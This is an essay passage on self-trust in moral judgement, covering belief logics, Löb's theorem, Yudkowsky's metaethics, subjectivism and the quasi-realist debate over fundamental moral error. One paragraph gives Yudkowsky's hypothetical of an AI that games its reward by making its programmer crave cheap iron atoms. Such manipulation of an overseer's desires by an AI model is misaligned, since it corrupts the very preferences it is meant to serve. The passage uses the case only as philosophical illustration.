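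### The standard logic of belief

The system that logicians most often use for belief is KD45. It has four main principles about what a person believes:

- **K.** If she believes "if p, then q" and believes p, she believes q.
- **D.** She never believes both p and not-p.
- **4.** If she believes p, she believes that she believes it.
- **5.** If she doesn't believe p, she believes that she doesn't.

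These principles make everyone conceited. For any proposition p, Dana either believes p or doesn't. If she believes p, she also believes "if I believe p, then p", because it follows from p. If she doesn't believe p, then by principle 5 she believes that she doesn't. "If I believe p, then p" follows from that too, since that makes its "if" part false. So in either case she believes that she is accurate about p.

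KD45 is nevertheless consistent. All its principles hold, for instance, for someone who believes every truth that its language can express and nothing else. Conceit leads to no contradiction here because the language has no sentences that refer to themselves. If we add a sentence equivalent to "I don't believe this sentence", Smullyan's argument applies, and the believer ends up with contradictory beliefs, which D rules out.

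This problem has been known for decades. A result by the logician Richard Montague had led researchers away from treating belief as a property of sentences and towards modal logics such as KD45. In *Self-Reference, Knowledge, Belief, and Modality*, Perlis (1986) showed that these logics have no advantage once they include self-reference.

Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, argues that a logic for humanlike agents must include self-referential sentences, because people understand them. He therefore replaces principles 4 and 5 with the condition that a person believes p only if, for all she believes, she might know p. A second version has a weaker condition, that for all she *knows*, she might know p. He considers requiring her to believe that all her beliefs are knowledge, but rejects this as overconfident. It would also bring back principle 4. Without principle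 4, Dana can't assume at line 2 that she will notice her own judgement, so Löb's theorem no longer follows.

But Ahrenbach's logics also cover knowledge, and his solution fails there. Both versions keep the principle that whatever a person knows is true, and the rule that she knows whatever the logic proves. Together these produce a contradiction from the sentence "I don't know this sentence." If I know it, it is true, so I don't know it. Therefore I don't know it. But that is the sentence itself, so the logic has proved it, and by the rule I do know it. This contradiction doesn't depend on principle 4. *Forever Undecided* contains a version of the same argument, about a native who says, "You will never know that I am a knight." Smullyan remarks there that the contradiction arises even if the reasoner doesn't know what he knows.

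Ahrenbach counts a logic as safe if it lacks one of the conditions for Löb's proof, and this example shows that his test is too weak. The argument doesn't affect the part of his logics that deals only with belief, since beliefs can be false. But giving up awareness of his own beliefs wouldn't keep a conceited believer from error, because Smullyan's reasoner acquired his false belief before the argument used that awareness.

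KD45 also shows that it can take very little to believe in one's own accuracy. Its argument for conceit depends on principle 5, the assumption that Dana can tell what she doesn't believe. This is a fair idealization of her present moral beliefs, but it is much less plausible for everything she will ever conclude, because she can't check her future judgements for a missing verdict.

### Trusting a list and trusting whatever one will judge

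Suppose Dana goes back to her separate card, which now endorses whatever follows from a list of all her present moral beliefs. She tries the six lines again, with J(A) meaning "A follows from the list". At line 5 she concludes that S is correct. But line 6 holds only if S follows from the list, and she reached S by relying on the card. So the argument stops there, as it does in PA+1.

The card does make false beliefs on the list harder to correct. Suppose one of them is "Promises to people who have let me down don't count." Whenever a friend argues against it, Dana can reply that the belief is on the list, that everything on the list is true, and that the friend must therefore be mistaken. She can defend any belief on the list this way, however bad. But the card permits her to sell her friend's furniture only if the list already does, directly or by implication.

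She could even extend her trust indefinitely by writing a new card every Sunday that endorses the list and all the earlier cards. This corresponds to the series PA+1, PA+2 and so on, in which no system endorses itself. It would be a terrible way to make moral judgements, since she would never remove an error, but it wouldn't let her prove whatever she liked.

The exception is a list that includes the belief "Some of the beliefs on this list are false". The card contradicts that belief, so any conclusion follows. A person who admits that some of her moral beliefs are mistaken therefore can't consistently trust all of them, even if the list of beliefs is fixed.

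Now suppose that Dana trusts every judgement she will make, including those she reaches by relying on this trust. At line 5 she judges S correct, and it no longer matters that she relied on her own accuracy to do so. Line 6 follows, so she can justify anything, and her position resembles Self-PA.

The argument depends on whether the judgements Dana trusts can draw on that trust, not on whether she has already made them. She might trust her immediate gut reactions to particular acts, including reactions she hasn't had yet. These reactions don't come from reasoning about her own reliability. Judging S correct at line 5 does, so it isn't a gut reaction and the argument stops again. Her gut reactions may lead her to do appalling things, but trusting them doesn't justify anything beyond what she feels in her gut to be right.

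The commenter who coined the term "self-right" in response to Yudkowsky's *No License To Be Human* overlooked this difference. The commenter warns that if we assume our current understanding of right is accurate, we can "(falsely) justify anything". But our *current* understanding is a fixed list, and assuming that it is accurate takes us only to what the commenter calls "right+1". The commenter also says we have already begun to explore right+1, apparently without disaster. The warning is correct only for self-right, in which the understanding we trust includes the assumption that it is accurate.

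Another reader of the post considered the rule that whatever I think right is right, and warned that someone who accepts it could end up approving of any act at all. This follows if "think" includes thoughts that the person reaches by using the rule. If it covers only what the person already thinks, the rule leads to no new moral judgements.

Yudkowsky trusts induction and Occam's razor (the preference for simpler explanations), and uses both to think about whether they are reliable. In the post he hopes this makes him "PA+1, not Self-PA", since he trusts those particular methods and would not trust others merely because he had adopted them. This is the right distinction, and his "hopefully" is appropriate because nobody has a written list of the methods they reason by, and it is hard to be sure that trusting those methods isn't one of them.

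### Weaker kinds of self-trust

Most people who trust their moral judgement would claim only that it is usually right. The argument then fails at line 4. "Most of my moral judgements are right" and "I judge that breaking my promise is right" don't together imply that breaking the promise is right, since that judgement could be one of the exceptions.

The weaker claim raises its own puzzle, the preface paradox, which the philosopher D. C. Makinson described in 1965. An author believes every statement in her book, but writes in the preface that the book is bound to contain some mistakes. Each of her beliefs seems reasonable, but they can't all be true. Dana is in the same position if she believes each item on her list and also believes that some of them are false.

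Suppose that Dana has 100 moral beliefs, that each has a 99 per cent chance of being true, and that the chances are independent. The chance that all of them are true is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent. She therefore has good reason to rely on each belief and also to expect at least one of them to be false. She should stop treating a long conjunction of nearly certain beliefs as nearly certain too.

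In *Forever Undecided*, Smullyan asks the reader to prove that a reasoner who believes he has at least one false belief is right. If he were wrong, all his beliefs would be true, including this one, which is a contradiction. The proof doesn't carry over to the belief "some of my *moral* beliefs are false", because that needn't be a moral belief itself. If it isn't, it could be false without contradiction, since all of the reasoner's moral beliefs could be true.

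Putting "probably" into her moral verdicts doesn't help Dana either if she then trusts those weaker verdicts without exception. Let A be "breaking my promise is probably right", and suppose she accepts that whenever she judges something probably right, it is probably right. With the matching change to S, the six lines prove A again, and they equally prove that breaking the promise is probably wrong. She also has to allow for mistakes in her judgements of probability.

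A similar problem arises for artificial agents that can rewrite themselves. Such an agent may want to build a successor that reasons as it does and rely on whatever the successor proves, but Löb's theorem makes this trust hard to justify, a problem researchers call the Löbian obstacle. According to *Löb's theorem*, a LessWrong discussion, the obstacle was a major topic at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute from about 2011 to 2016, and became less important after Scott Garrabrant and colleagues found a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements and improve them over time.

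In 2013, Paul Christiano and three co-authors, including Yudkowsky, proposed a way for a reasoner to have nearly complete knowledge of its own probabilities. Their principle is that if a reasoner's confidence in a statement lies strictly between two values, the reasoner is certain that its confidence lies between them. They proved that a reasoner can satisfy this principle without contradiction even if its language contains self-referential sentences.

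Suppose Dana satisfies the principle, and consider the sentence "My confidence in this sentence is below 90 per cent." If her confidence were above 90 per cent, she would be certain of that, and so certain that the sentence was false. If it were below 90 per cent, she would be certain that the sentence was true. Both cases are contradictory, so her confidence must be exactly 90 per cent. She can be certain that it is within any margin of 90 per cent, however small, but not that it is exactly 90 per cent, and this slight uncertainty prevents the paradox.

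When Yudkowsky announced the result in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, he wrote that it did not yet remove the Löbian obstacle. Removing it would require a version that a computer could use and a demonstration of how a self-modifying agent would use it. The result also does less for Dana than "self-trust" suggests. It would let her know almost exactly how confident she is that breaking her promise is right. It would not show whether her confidence is any guide to what is right, since a fanatic could know the same thing about his own convictions.

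## Whether "right" could mean "what I judge right"

Dana's argument on Friday night needed the premise that her moral judgement is accurate, and she could try to make that premise true by definition. According to simple subjectivism, "X is right" means "I now judge X right", where "I" refers to the speaker and "now" to the moment of speaking. If that is what Dana means by "right", then staying at home was right because she judged it right.

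As it stands, the definition is circular. If "right" means "what I judge right", then to judge that staying at home is right is to judge that I judge it right, which is to judge that I judge that I judge it right, and so on. We never learn what Dana thinks about staying at home. Subjectivists can avoid this by replacing the judgement with an attitude. *Quasi-Realism for Realists* (Streumer 2025) describes a version on which "is wrong" ascribes a property that an act has when the person using the word disapproves of it. Someone can disapprove of an act without having the word "wrong", so this definition has content. The problems below apply to both versions, with one small exception.

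### What the definition costs

To be mistaken about staying at home, Dana would have to judge it right when it isn't, or fail to judge it right when it is. The definition rules out both, though on the attitude version she can still misread her own attitudes. The definition also makes her deliberation rather strange. Suppose she is undecided early on Friday evening and asks herself whether staying at home would be right. She hasn't judged it right, so the answer is no, and she can learn this just by noticing that she is undecided.

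On this view, disagreement disappears as well. When Dana says that staying at home is right and her friend says that it isn't, Dana is reporting that she judges it right and the friend is reporting not judging it right. Both reports are true, and they conflict no more than "I'm hungry" and "I'm not" do when two different people say them. A subjectivist can point out that the two still want different things to happen on Saturday, but the friend's complaint was that Dana is mistaken, and this view implies that she isn't.

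If "right" meant "what I judge right", moral progress would also be impossible. Suppose Dana used to think it was fine to read her sister's letters, and now thinks it was wrong all along. Under this definition, both judgements were true when she made them, so she has changed her mind without correcting a mistake. The same would apply to a slaveholder who became an abolitionist.

Ludwig Wittgenstein described a similar situation in section 258 of his *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). A man writes "S" in his diary whenever he has a certain sensation, and he has nothing to check the entries against except his impression that the same sensation has come back. Whatever seems right to him is right, and Wittgenstein concludes that we can't talk about "right" here at all. He was writing about the correct use of a sign, but the point carries over to ethics. If Dana's judgement can't be wrong,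 then "my judgement is accurate" adds nothing to "I have made a judgement". That doesn't answer her flatmate, who already knew Dana had made a judgement and asked why staying at home was all right.

In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks a related question about whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. We can ask the same about Dana's judgement. If she judges that breaking her promise is wrong because it *is* wrong, its wrongness doesn't depend on her judgement. If it is wrong because she judges it so, she can't have been responding to its wrongness and must have had some other basis, such as the van her friend has hired.

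Subjectivists have a partial answer, which Streumer gives in discussing lying. On the attitude version, for an act to be wrong is for the speaker to disapprove of it. That disapproval is not one of the facts that make lying wrong, and a subjectivist can cite the same facts as everyone else, such as that lying undermines trust. This seems fair, but if Dana had felt nothing about the van, leaving her friend standing beside it would not have been wrong in her sense of the word, which is hard to accept.

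The definition can also license far more than it seems to. It makes "breaking my promise is right" equivalent to "I judge that breaking my promise is right", just as Henkin's sentence is equivalent to its own provability. PA proves Henkin's sentence, and by the same argument a subjectivist who met the conditions for Löb's theorem would conclude that breaking the promise is right. She would be correct, since under the definition judging the act right makes it right. She would also conclude that every act is right and that every act is wrong, and these conclusions would contradict each other only if she also held that no act can be both. Real people don't reason like this, so in practice the definition licenses only what they judge right.

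### The pill

What people judge right can change for bad reasons. In *The Meaning of Right*, a 2008 post, Yudkowsky imagines that someone slips him a pill that makes him want to kill people. Suppose that a similar pill would make Dana judge murder right. Under simple subjectivism, taking it makes murder right, in the only sense of "right" she will then have. Before she takes it, she can still truly say "Murder would be wrong even then", because "wrong" depends on what she judges at the time of speaking. But after she takes it, "Murder is wrong" will be false when she says it, although nothing about murder has changed. People who kept falling short of their own standards could also take a pill to lower them instead of behaving better.

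Yudkowsky came to the problem by thinking about machines. In *Morality as Fixed Computation*, also from 2008, he imagines a powerful AI instructed to do what its programmer wants. It scores 20 points if the programmer weakly wants X and there are 20 units of X, and 60 points if the programmer strongly wants Y and there are 30 units of Y. If X is scarce and Y is something like iron atoms, the AI scores best by making the programmer crave Y and then producing it in bulk. Hardly anyone would call that a good future, which suggests that we don't use "good" to mean "whatever we want at the time".

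A reader objected that people do alter their own desires. Ascetics train themselves to want less, and many people would take a pill that made vegetable juice taste like a milkshake. Another reader replied that these people change their desires to serve ultimate aims that stay the same. That seems right, at least about the juice. Someone who takes the pill for her health already cared about her health, so she wouldn't take a pill that made bleach delicious.

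### Pebblesorters

Yudkowsky instead accepts that our minds determine what the word "right" refers to, but denies that our judgements determine which acts are right. He uses a parable, *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps*, to separate these two claims, which are easy to confuse.

The Pebblesorters care only about sorting pebbles into correct heaps. They can't say what makes a heap correct, but the reader can work out that the number of pebbles must be prime (greater than 1 and divisible only by 1 and itself). A leader called Biko once declared a heap of 91 correct, and his followers built many more. Centuries later the Pebblesorters realized that 91 was incorrect (it is 7 times 13) and scattered the heaps with some regret. Two countries later fought a nuclear war over heaps of 1,957. The war ended when a philosopher placed a heap of 103 beside a heap of 19 (103 times 19 is 1,957).

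Biko was sincere but wrong, although nobody on his planet could have stated the standard he had violated. So the Pebblesorters can make mistakes, disagree and improve, even though their caring about primes is only a fact about their psychology. The story's Heap Relativists, who say that opinions about heaps merely drift and that progress is an illusion, are also wrong about 91.

The Pebblesorters, however, are talking about primes, so they are not mistaken about *morality*. Yudkowsky uses "p-right" for what they are talking about. A Pebblesorter thinks that one p-should split a heap of 38 into two heaps of 19, and a human can agree, since 19 is prime and 38 isn't. The Pebblesorter can agree in turn that splitting the heap saves nobody's life. Since neither has to deny what the other says, the Pebblesorters' existence doesn't show that there is a rival theory of right and wrong that might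 turn out to be true.

In *The Meaning of Right*, Yudkowsky compares "right" to "sexy". Who counts as sexy can vary with the admirer, or we can fix one particular taste and ask only who satisfies it. He thinks "right" works in the second way. Whether an act is right depends on whether a child lived, whether anyone else died, whether people are happy and in control of their own lives, and many other things that nobody can list in full. It does not also depend on who is judging.

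In *No License To Be Human*, Yudkowsky refuses to call this standard "h-right", the natural counterpart to "p-right", because the prefix suggests that an act is right *because* humans favor it. Someone who pulls a child off a railway track does it because the child would otherwise die, not because it is what humans do. That would be a poor reason anyway, since humans also do a great deal of torturing. He therefore claims that being human doesn't license anything. The term "h-right" seems harmless if it names the same list of considerations. It is a problem only if it comes to mean "whatever humans value", because then a pill in the water supply that altered human values could change what is h-right.

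He gives a similar answer to a man who says that interracial marriage disgusts him and that this is his moral intuition. The man has *mentioned* an intuition where he should have *used* one. Using an intuition means making an ordinary moral argument, for instance that such a marriage hurts nobody if both people consent. Yudkowsky holds that no general principle requires us to obey our intuitions, so reporting one doesn't win the argument. Dana made the same mistake when she cited her own verdict to her flatmate.

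### How a fixed reference blocks the pill

Let R be the standard that "right" names when Dana uses it today. Suppose she will take the pill tomorrow. To find out whether murder would be right in that situation, we check it against R. R concerns such things as whether people live or die, and the murderer's having taken a pill doesn't change whether the victim dies, so murder would still be wrong.

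Tomorrow, Dana will say that murder is right. If her word "right" still names R, her statement will be false. If the pill has changed the word's meaning so that it names some other standard, K, which murder satisfies, her statement will be true, but it will have no more to do with rightness than the Pebblesorters' remarks do. Similarly, if everyone began to use "five" for the number six, the sentence "two plus three is five" would become false, but two and three would still add up to the same number.

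Today's Dana therefore can't use the pill to put herself in the right. R also gives her a strong reason not to take it, because taking it would probably get people killed.

But tomorrow's Dana can make the same argument in reverse. Her "right" names K, so she can point out that an antidote wouldn't make it right to spare people, and refuse to take one. Fixing the reference of "right" prevents a change of judgement from changing what is right, but it doesn't give someone who doubts R any independent reason to prefer it to K.

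Another question is what fixes the reference of words like "right" and "should". The philosopher Toby Ord summarized Yudkowsky's view as the claim that I should do something if I would try to do it once I was fully informed. Yudkowsky rejected this summary in *Morality as Fixed Computation*, saying instead that I should do something if it answers a question like "What will save my people, and how can we all have more fun?", with a thousand or so other clauses. In the comments, Ord asked where this question comes from. If someone's preferences change, does her word "should" change its meaning, or was she mistaken before or after the change? And does it matter whether the change came from learning something?

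Yudkowsky wants to say that people discover moral errors, so he can't take "right" to name only a person's present values. He says the standard it names also includes the moral arguments that would sway the person if she heard them. A conversation with an abolitionist can then show a slaveholder what his standard already implied, whereas a pill that changed his values would replace the standard. This distinction works well enough for clear cases, but ten years in a persuasive sect could be described as either revealing what a person's standard implied or replacing it. Adding that what counts as an argument is also part of the standard doesn't help much.

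### Is this relativism?

Several commenters thought that Yudkowsky had described relativism under another name. One granted that an act objectively meets or fails a particular person's standard, but saw no objective way to show that one standard is more correct than another, except by using the standards themselves. Ord agreed that most people would call this relativism, or more technically anti-realism.

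The best reply is that a word's meaning always depends on its speakers, but this doesn't make what they say with it relative. English speakers settled what "mammal" means, but not whether whales are mammals. Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, makes the same point about communities that use "good" for different properties. On this account, each community can be stating mind-independent facts, and only the choice of property depends on the speakers. "Murder is wrong", as Dana uses it today, is true no matter who considers it. This view doesn't fit Gowans's definition of relativism, on which moral truth is relative to a group's convictions or practices.

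The commenters are right that the view offers no neutral judge, and Yudkowsky says so himself. He thinks no moral argument would persuade every possible mind, such as one that only wants more paperclips. Whether to call that relativism is mostly a choice of label.

The charge is more damaging when it concerns two human beings. If each person's "right" refers to a standard set by her own values and the arguments that would move her, Dana and her friend may mean different standards by the word. Both may then be speaking truly, and this view, like simple subjectivism, fails to account for their disagreement. Yudkowsky answers that human minds are very alike. Three people who find a pie will all think of dividing it into thirds, and he expects that people in most moral disputes have rough approximations of nearly the same standard. He makes an exception for psychopaths. His answer is an empirical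 claim, and it could be false for some pairs of people without either of them noticing, because they would go on arguing in the same words.

In *LessWrong on morality and logic*, the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci (2013) criticizes a later version of the view on different grounds. He agrees that no physical change to the universe could make it right to kill babies. But Yudkowsky had added that moral judgement is logic "all the way down", and Pigliucci objects that logic needs axioms, which in this case come from human biology. This is surely correct as an explanation of why we care about babies and not paperclips, and Yudkowsky also traces our values to evolution. But if facts about human biology were *premises* in moral arguments, altering human biology could alter the conclusions, and some physical change could make killing babies right after all. To be consistent, Pigliucci can therefore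 mean only that biology explains our values.

### Copying the expressivists

Yudkowsky's view resembles reductive realism, which holds that moral properties exist and can also be described in non-moral terms. Streumer discusses the charge that reductive realists are relativists. Suppose that "wrong" ascribes whatever property a person would apply the word to after considering all the relevant facts. If Susan would then apply it to acts that fail to maximize happiness, and Fred to acts that violate Kant's categorical imperative, their conflicting judgements can both be true, which is the same difficulty as with Dana and her friend.

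Streumer thinks reductive realists can borrow a solution from expressivists, who hold that moral judgements express attitudes such as disapproval. Expressivists have had to explain why people say things like "Lying would still be wrong even if we didn't think so". Those known as quasi-realists answer that this sentence expresses disapproval of lying even in circumstances where we don't disapprove of it. They similarly say that someone who admits she could be mistaken about what is wrong is expressing approval of being willing to revise her attitudes when she learns more.

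According to Streumer, a reductive realist can give each of these sentences a matching property. Even on the attitude version of subjectivism, "Lying would still be wrong even if we didn't think so" can ascribe to lying the property of being something the speaker disapproves of even in circumstances in which she wouldn't disapprove of it. The sentence is true if the speaker has that attitude. The same account works for the pill case, since Dana today disapproves of murders committed after she takes the pill.

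To account for disagreement, Streumer makes the truth of a moral judgement depend on the attitude of the person assessing it, rather than the person who made it. Suppose that Fred disapproves of lying and Susan doesn't. Susan's claim that lying isn't wrong is false when Fred assesses it, because he disapproves of lying. Fred's claim that lying is wrong is likewise false when Susan assesses it. To call both claims true, a person would need two incompatible attitudes.

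Robust realists, who deny that all moral properties can be described in non-moral terms, will say that this only mimics their view. Although nobody can count both judgements as accurate, Fred's is still accurate as Fred assesses it and Susan's as Susan assesses it, and robust realism rules this out too. Streumer accepts this description and adds that the borrowed moves make the situation hard to see from inside anyone's moral outlook. He concludes only that if the moves work for expressivists, they also work for reductive realists, so a robust realist could still infer that they work for neither.

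In the pill case, these moves let today's Dana say everything she wants to say about tomorrow's murders, and they also let tomorrow's Dana say the opposite with equal truth by her own assessment. Robust realism does imply that at least one of them is mistaken, but neither of them can use it to work out which.

### "Ought" and its twin

Clarke-Doane argues that even if robust realists are right and Dana knows all the moral facts, she could still wonder what to do. In his comments on the philosopher Timothy Williamson's book *Good as Usual* (2025), he agrees that there are moral truths independent of our minds but objects that knowing them doesn't settle our decisions.

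Suppose an agent ought to kill one person to save five, but ought-twin *not* to, where "ought-twin" names a different property. She might know every fact about both properties and still have to choose between doing what she ought and doing what she ought-twin. She can't settle this by noting that she ought to do what she ought, because she also ought-twin to do what she ought-twin. Knowing which property the English word "ought" names doesn't help either, so fixing the reference of "right" doesn't answer her question.

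Clarke-Doane considers several replies on Williamson's behalf. One is that moral properties are more natural than their twins, meaning they mark a deeper division in the world. He answers with an example from the philosopher Matti Eklund. Two communities use "tasty" for different foods, and one community's word happens to track a chemical element. That wouldn't show that its members have better taste. If "natural" instead means something we ought to be guided by, there will be a "natural-twin" too. Another reply denies that the twin properties exist, but this leaves open whether to be guided by the moral ones at all.

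The most promising reply is that there is no gap, because asking whether to do something is the same as asking whether one ought to do it. Clarke-Doane responds with a dilemma about the claim that knowing what one ought to do "settles" what to do. If this claim states a further fact, then settling has a twin too. If it expresses a commitment, then that commitment, rather than any fact, has closed the question.

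A realist can accept a good deal of this. The question "Which of the two should I act on?" contains the word "should", and taken literally, its answer is that she should do what she ought. If we remove every such word from the question, only a decision remains, and it is no defect in facts that we still have to make it. Clarke-Doane's best rejoinder is that many realists promised more. He quotes David Enoch, who holds that normative facts are *for* deciding what to do. Clarke-Doane's argument seems strong against that promise.

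He also doubts that we need moral knowledge to decide what to do. To decide whether to help a drowning child, we need to know that the child is drowning and that we can help, but perhaps not that helping would be good. This fits Yudkowsky's account of what moves people. Dana cares about her friend and has no interest in the size of heaps, and she has never weighed rightness against p-rightness to choose between them.

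An agent who chooses the twin gets no license from it. If Dana takes the pill and then does what she ought-twin to do, she still does what she ought not to do. Her choice changes neither what she ought to do nor what she ought-twin to do. Under simple subjectivism, by contrast, she could have made the act right just by judging it right.

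## Whether one's deepest moral beliefs could be false

Under simple subjectivism, Dana cannot be wrong about what is right. Expressivists also start from attitudes, but most want to leave room for moral mistakes, and it isn't obvious that they can. In *Error and the Limits of Quasi-Realism*, Bex-Priestley (2018) illustrates the problem by comparing beliefs with desires. If Dana believes that the cat is on the mat and it isn't, she has made a mistake. If she merely wants it to be there, her desire is unsatisfied, but she needn't have got anything wrong.

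Expressivists can easily explain how other people's moral judgements could be false. On the account of truth that most expressivists now favor, "It is true that stealing is wrong" expresses the same disapproval as "Stealing is wrong", so calling someone else's moral judgement false is just a way of disagreeing with it. But this doesn't explain how an expressivist could think that one of her own current judgements might be false. Gamester (2021) points out in *Fallibility without Facts* that the account only gives her new ways of saying what she already thinks.

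### Moral doubt and the ship at sea

Simon Blackburn, the British philosopher who began the quasi-realist programme, offered an explanation of moral doubt in his 1998 book *Ruling Passions*. He admires information, sensitivity, maturity, imagination and coherence, and he knows that people who lack them form bad opinions. He thinks it would be "unpardonably smug" to think that he couldn't have the same defects. So when he fears that one of his opinions is mistaken, he fears that he would give it up if he became better informed, more imaginative and so on.

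Suppose Dana believes that promises to people who have let her down don't count. On Blackburn's account, to doubt this is to think that she might drop the belief if, say, she vividly imagined being the friend who is waiting for her. To have that doubt, she needs only some idea of better and worse ways to form opinions, which she already has, and she doesn't have to compare her belief with a moral fact.

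But that idea also consists of her own attitudes, which could be defective too. Blackburn answers with an image from the Austrian philosopher Otto Neurath, who compared our knowledge to a ship that its sailors must rebuild at sea. They can replace any plank, but only while standing on others, and they never reach a dry dock where they could take the whole ship apart. Dana can use her respect for coherence to examine her admiration for maturity, and vice versa. Gamester prefers this picture to a hierarchy of standards, because nothing could correct the standards at the top.

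Since an improvement can change a person's standards, it can also change what she will count as the next improvement. Bex-Priestley imagines a great hall of possible observers, arranged by how sensitive and how well informed they are. His ideal is Irene, who scores 97 for sensitivity and 99 for information. But Irene may admire Jon, who may admire Karen, and if Bex-Priestley trusts Irene he had better trust her choice of ideal. The chain may end with someone like Edna, who is content where she is. It may also go on for ever, in which case he takes the truth to be whatever the observers agree on from some point onwards, or it may run in a circle, and then the truth is whatever everyone on the circle agrees on. (He doesn't mean that their agreement *makes* anything true, only that the best observers believe truths.)

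### Egan's argument

In *Quasi-realism and fundamental moral error* (2007), Andy Egan grants that Blackburn can explain many of our worries about being wrong, but thinks the explanation fails for fundamental moral error. A fundamental moral error is a moral belief that is stable and false. Egan calls a belief stable if it would survive every change that its holder would count as an improvement.

A "fundamental" error here is one beyond repair, so a person who is wrong about the most basic principles of ethics is not in fundamental error if she could still come to see her mistake. The definition leaves open *when* she has to approve of a change: now, when she makes it, or only when she looks back at the end. Ridge (2015), in *I Might Be Fundamentally Mistaken*, argues that she must approve of each change when she makes it, because then the holder of a stable belief has no rational way to abandon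 it.

Egan's argument runs as follows:

1. On Blackburn's account, a moral belief of mine is mistaken only if some improving change would lead me to abandon it.
2. If a belief of mine is stable, no improving change would lead me to abandon it.
3. So none of my stable moral beliefs is mistaken.
4. Other people's stable moral beliefs can be mistaken.
5. So I have a guarantee, in advance of any evidence, against a kind of moral error that other people can make.
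6. But nobody has a guarantee of that kind.

Cases like the philosopher Allan Gibbard's ideally coherent Caligula support line 4. Caligula's only aim is to make others suffer as much as possible. His outlook contains no contradictions, and it would survive any change he would call an improvement. Dana can still say that he is wrong, because she is judging him by her own standards. But when she judges her own stable beliefs, she uses the same standards that keep those beliefs in place.

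Line 6 is the thought Blackburn expressed when he refused to exempt himself from error. So a theory designed to be modest seems to lead to a form of self-endorsement, in which whatever Dana's judgement would settle on after improving itself by its own standards is true.

This guarantee is less useful to her on a Friday night than the assumption that her present judgement is accurate, since she can't tell which of her present beliefs are stable. It also doesn't make the six-line proof that breaking her promise is right work as it stands. The last line would now require her belief in the self-referential sentence to be stable, and the earlier lines show at most that she has reached that belief.

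### Blackburn's reply

In 2009 Blackburn replied that Egan had used "improving change" in two senses. Some changes *are* improvements, and some changes are ones that I would *regard* as improvements. He stated a principle for each:

- **(M)** If a belief is so entrenched in my outlook that nothing I could recognize as an improvement would dislodge it, it is true.
- **(I)** If a belief is so entrenched in my outlook that nothing that really is an improvement would dislodge it, it is true.

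Blackburn accepts (I) but rejects (M), which Egan needs. By Egan's definition, a stable belief survives every change that I would regard as an improvement. It doesn't follow that the belief survives every change that really is an improvement (line 2), because there may be improvements that I would fail to recognize.

To show how (M) can fail, Blackburn describes a spiral of decline in which each step feels like enlightenment. A man might, for example, decide that loyalty is sentimental and drop his old friends, then later decide that pity is weakness. Each time he thinks he is seeing more clearly, and in the end nothing he could recognize as an improvement would shake his contempt for other people. (M) implies that his contempt is justified, but (I) doesn't, because learning to pity people again would be an improvement whether or not he could see it.

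(I) is safe partly because it is nearly trivial. Replacing a false moral belief with a true one is presumably an improvement, so a belief that no improvement would dislodge can hardly be false. For the same reason, (I) gives nobody a special guarantee. It applies to Caligula's beliefs as much as to Dana's, and it doesn't help either of them identify which beliefs would survive every improvement.

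Blackburn also rejects line 1 as a reading of his view. He had explained what goes on in someone who worries about being wrong, and had not tried to say what moral error *is*. He thinks there is little to say about that. The judgement that stealing is wrong is mistaken if stealing isn't wrong, and to find out whether stealing is wrong, we have to think about stealing.

His example of a film's starting time shows how someone can trust a way of finding out more than a present belief. Suppose Dana believes that the film starts at eight, but trusts the cinema's listings more than her memory. She can consistently hold that belief and be ready to give it up if the listings show half past seven. Similarly, she can believe that a promise doesn't bind her, but trust calm, well-informed reflection more than she trusts that belief. So she can hold a moral belief and still take seriously the possibility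 that it is false.

This seems right for ordinary doubts, but it helps less with fundamental ones. The time in the listings doesn't depend on what Dana thinks, whereas her idea of calm, well-informed reflection is part of her outlook. If she is fundamentally mistaken, the reflection she trusts won't correct the mistake.

### What would the doubt consist of?

Sebastian Köhler objected in 2015 that Blackburn had exposed a slip in Egan's wording without meeting the challenge. According to Bex-Priestley's account, Köhler asks what state of mind the sentence "I might be stably mistaken" expresses. To think this about her belief that torture is wrong, Dana would have to believe that the belief would survive every change she considers an improvement, approve of some course of changes, and believe that the belief might not survive that course. But the changes she approves of are the ones she considers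 improvements, so Köhler concludes that these attitudes are inconsistent.

Köhler in effect defends line 2 for the special case of a person thinking about her own present beliefs. One could object that he assumes there is no difference for Dana between an improvement and what she regards as one, which Blackburn denies. Ridge doesn't think quasi-realists can complain about this. They promised to *earn* the right to say what realists say, so they have to describe the state of mind.

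The spiral of decline doesn't supply one. As in the pill case, Dana can judge a coarser future self by today's standards, which makes sense of her fear that she will get worse. But if she has already reached the bottom, she no longer has the standards she would need to recognize the decline. She can still say "Perhaps I'm there already", and Köhler asks what she would be expressing.

Ridge tries to answer the argument by challenging the step from "stable" to "not mistaken" at line 3. He distinguishes "would" from "might". He is extremely confident that his pen would fall if he dropped it, yet he allows that he might drop it and it might not fall. These thoughts are consistent because "would" concerns only situations much like the actual one, while "might" covers everything he hasn't completely ruled out, including a fairy holding up the pen. Similarly, he is confident that nothing would talk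 him out of thinking that pleasure is sometimes good as an end, and he doubts that even a moral saint would tell him otherwise. But he doesn't give this a probability of zero, so he can call the belief stable and still admit that it might be mistaken.

Egan could redefine stability so that a belief is stable only if no *possible* improvement could overturn it. Ridge agrees that someone who was certain her belief was stable in this sense couldn't think it might be mistaken. But he thinks nobody should be that certain. Clever colleagues of his have argued that nothing is good, and he can't reasonably give their arguments no weight. Anyone that certain is smug whether or not she is an expressivist, so her smugness is no objection to expressivism.

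Ridge's reply assumes that people can be more or less confident of a moral claim, and expressivists have no agreed account of what that means. A person may care enormously about something, or resist changing her mind about it, without being sure that she is right. Ridge admits that he is reducing two problems to one. In *Fallibility for Expressivists*, Beddor holds that "I might be mistaken" expresses moral uncertainty, so he too must explain moral uncertainty in expressivist terms.

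A more serious problem is that Ridge shows Dana can think "My belief is stable, and it could be mistaken", but Egan was asking about a different thought, "It could be that my belief is both stable and mistaken". Gamester illustrates the difference with Ridge's own example of a pen, which would fall, and could fail to fall, but could not both fall and fail to fall. For Ridge, the situations in which Dana's belief is mistaken are ones in which it turns out not to be stable, so Dana still cannot think that it could be both stable and mistaken.

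### Is immunity smug?

Bex-Priestley argues that expressivists should admit this. He holds that they are committed to the conditional "Necessarily, if my judgement is stable, then it is true", which no realist would accept. They needn't be certain that any of their judgements are stable. If Dana is an expressivist, she can consider that one of her judgements might be stable without her knowing it, but she can't coherently suppose that it would then be false.

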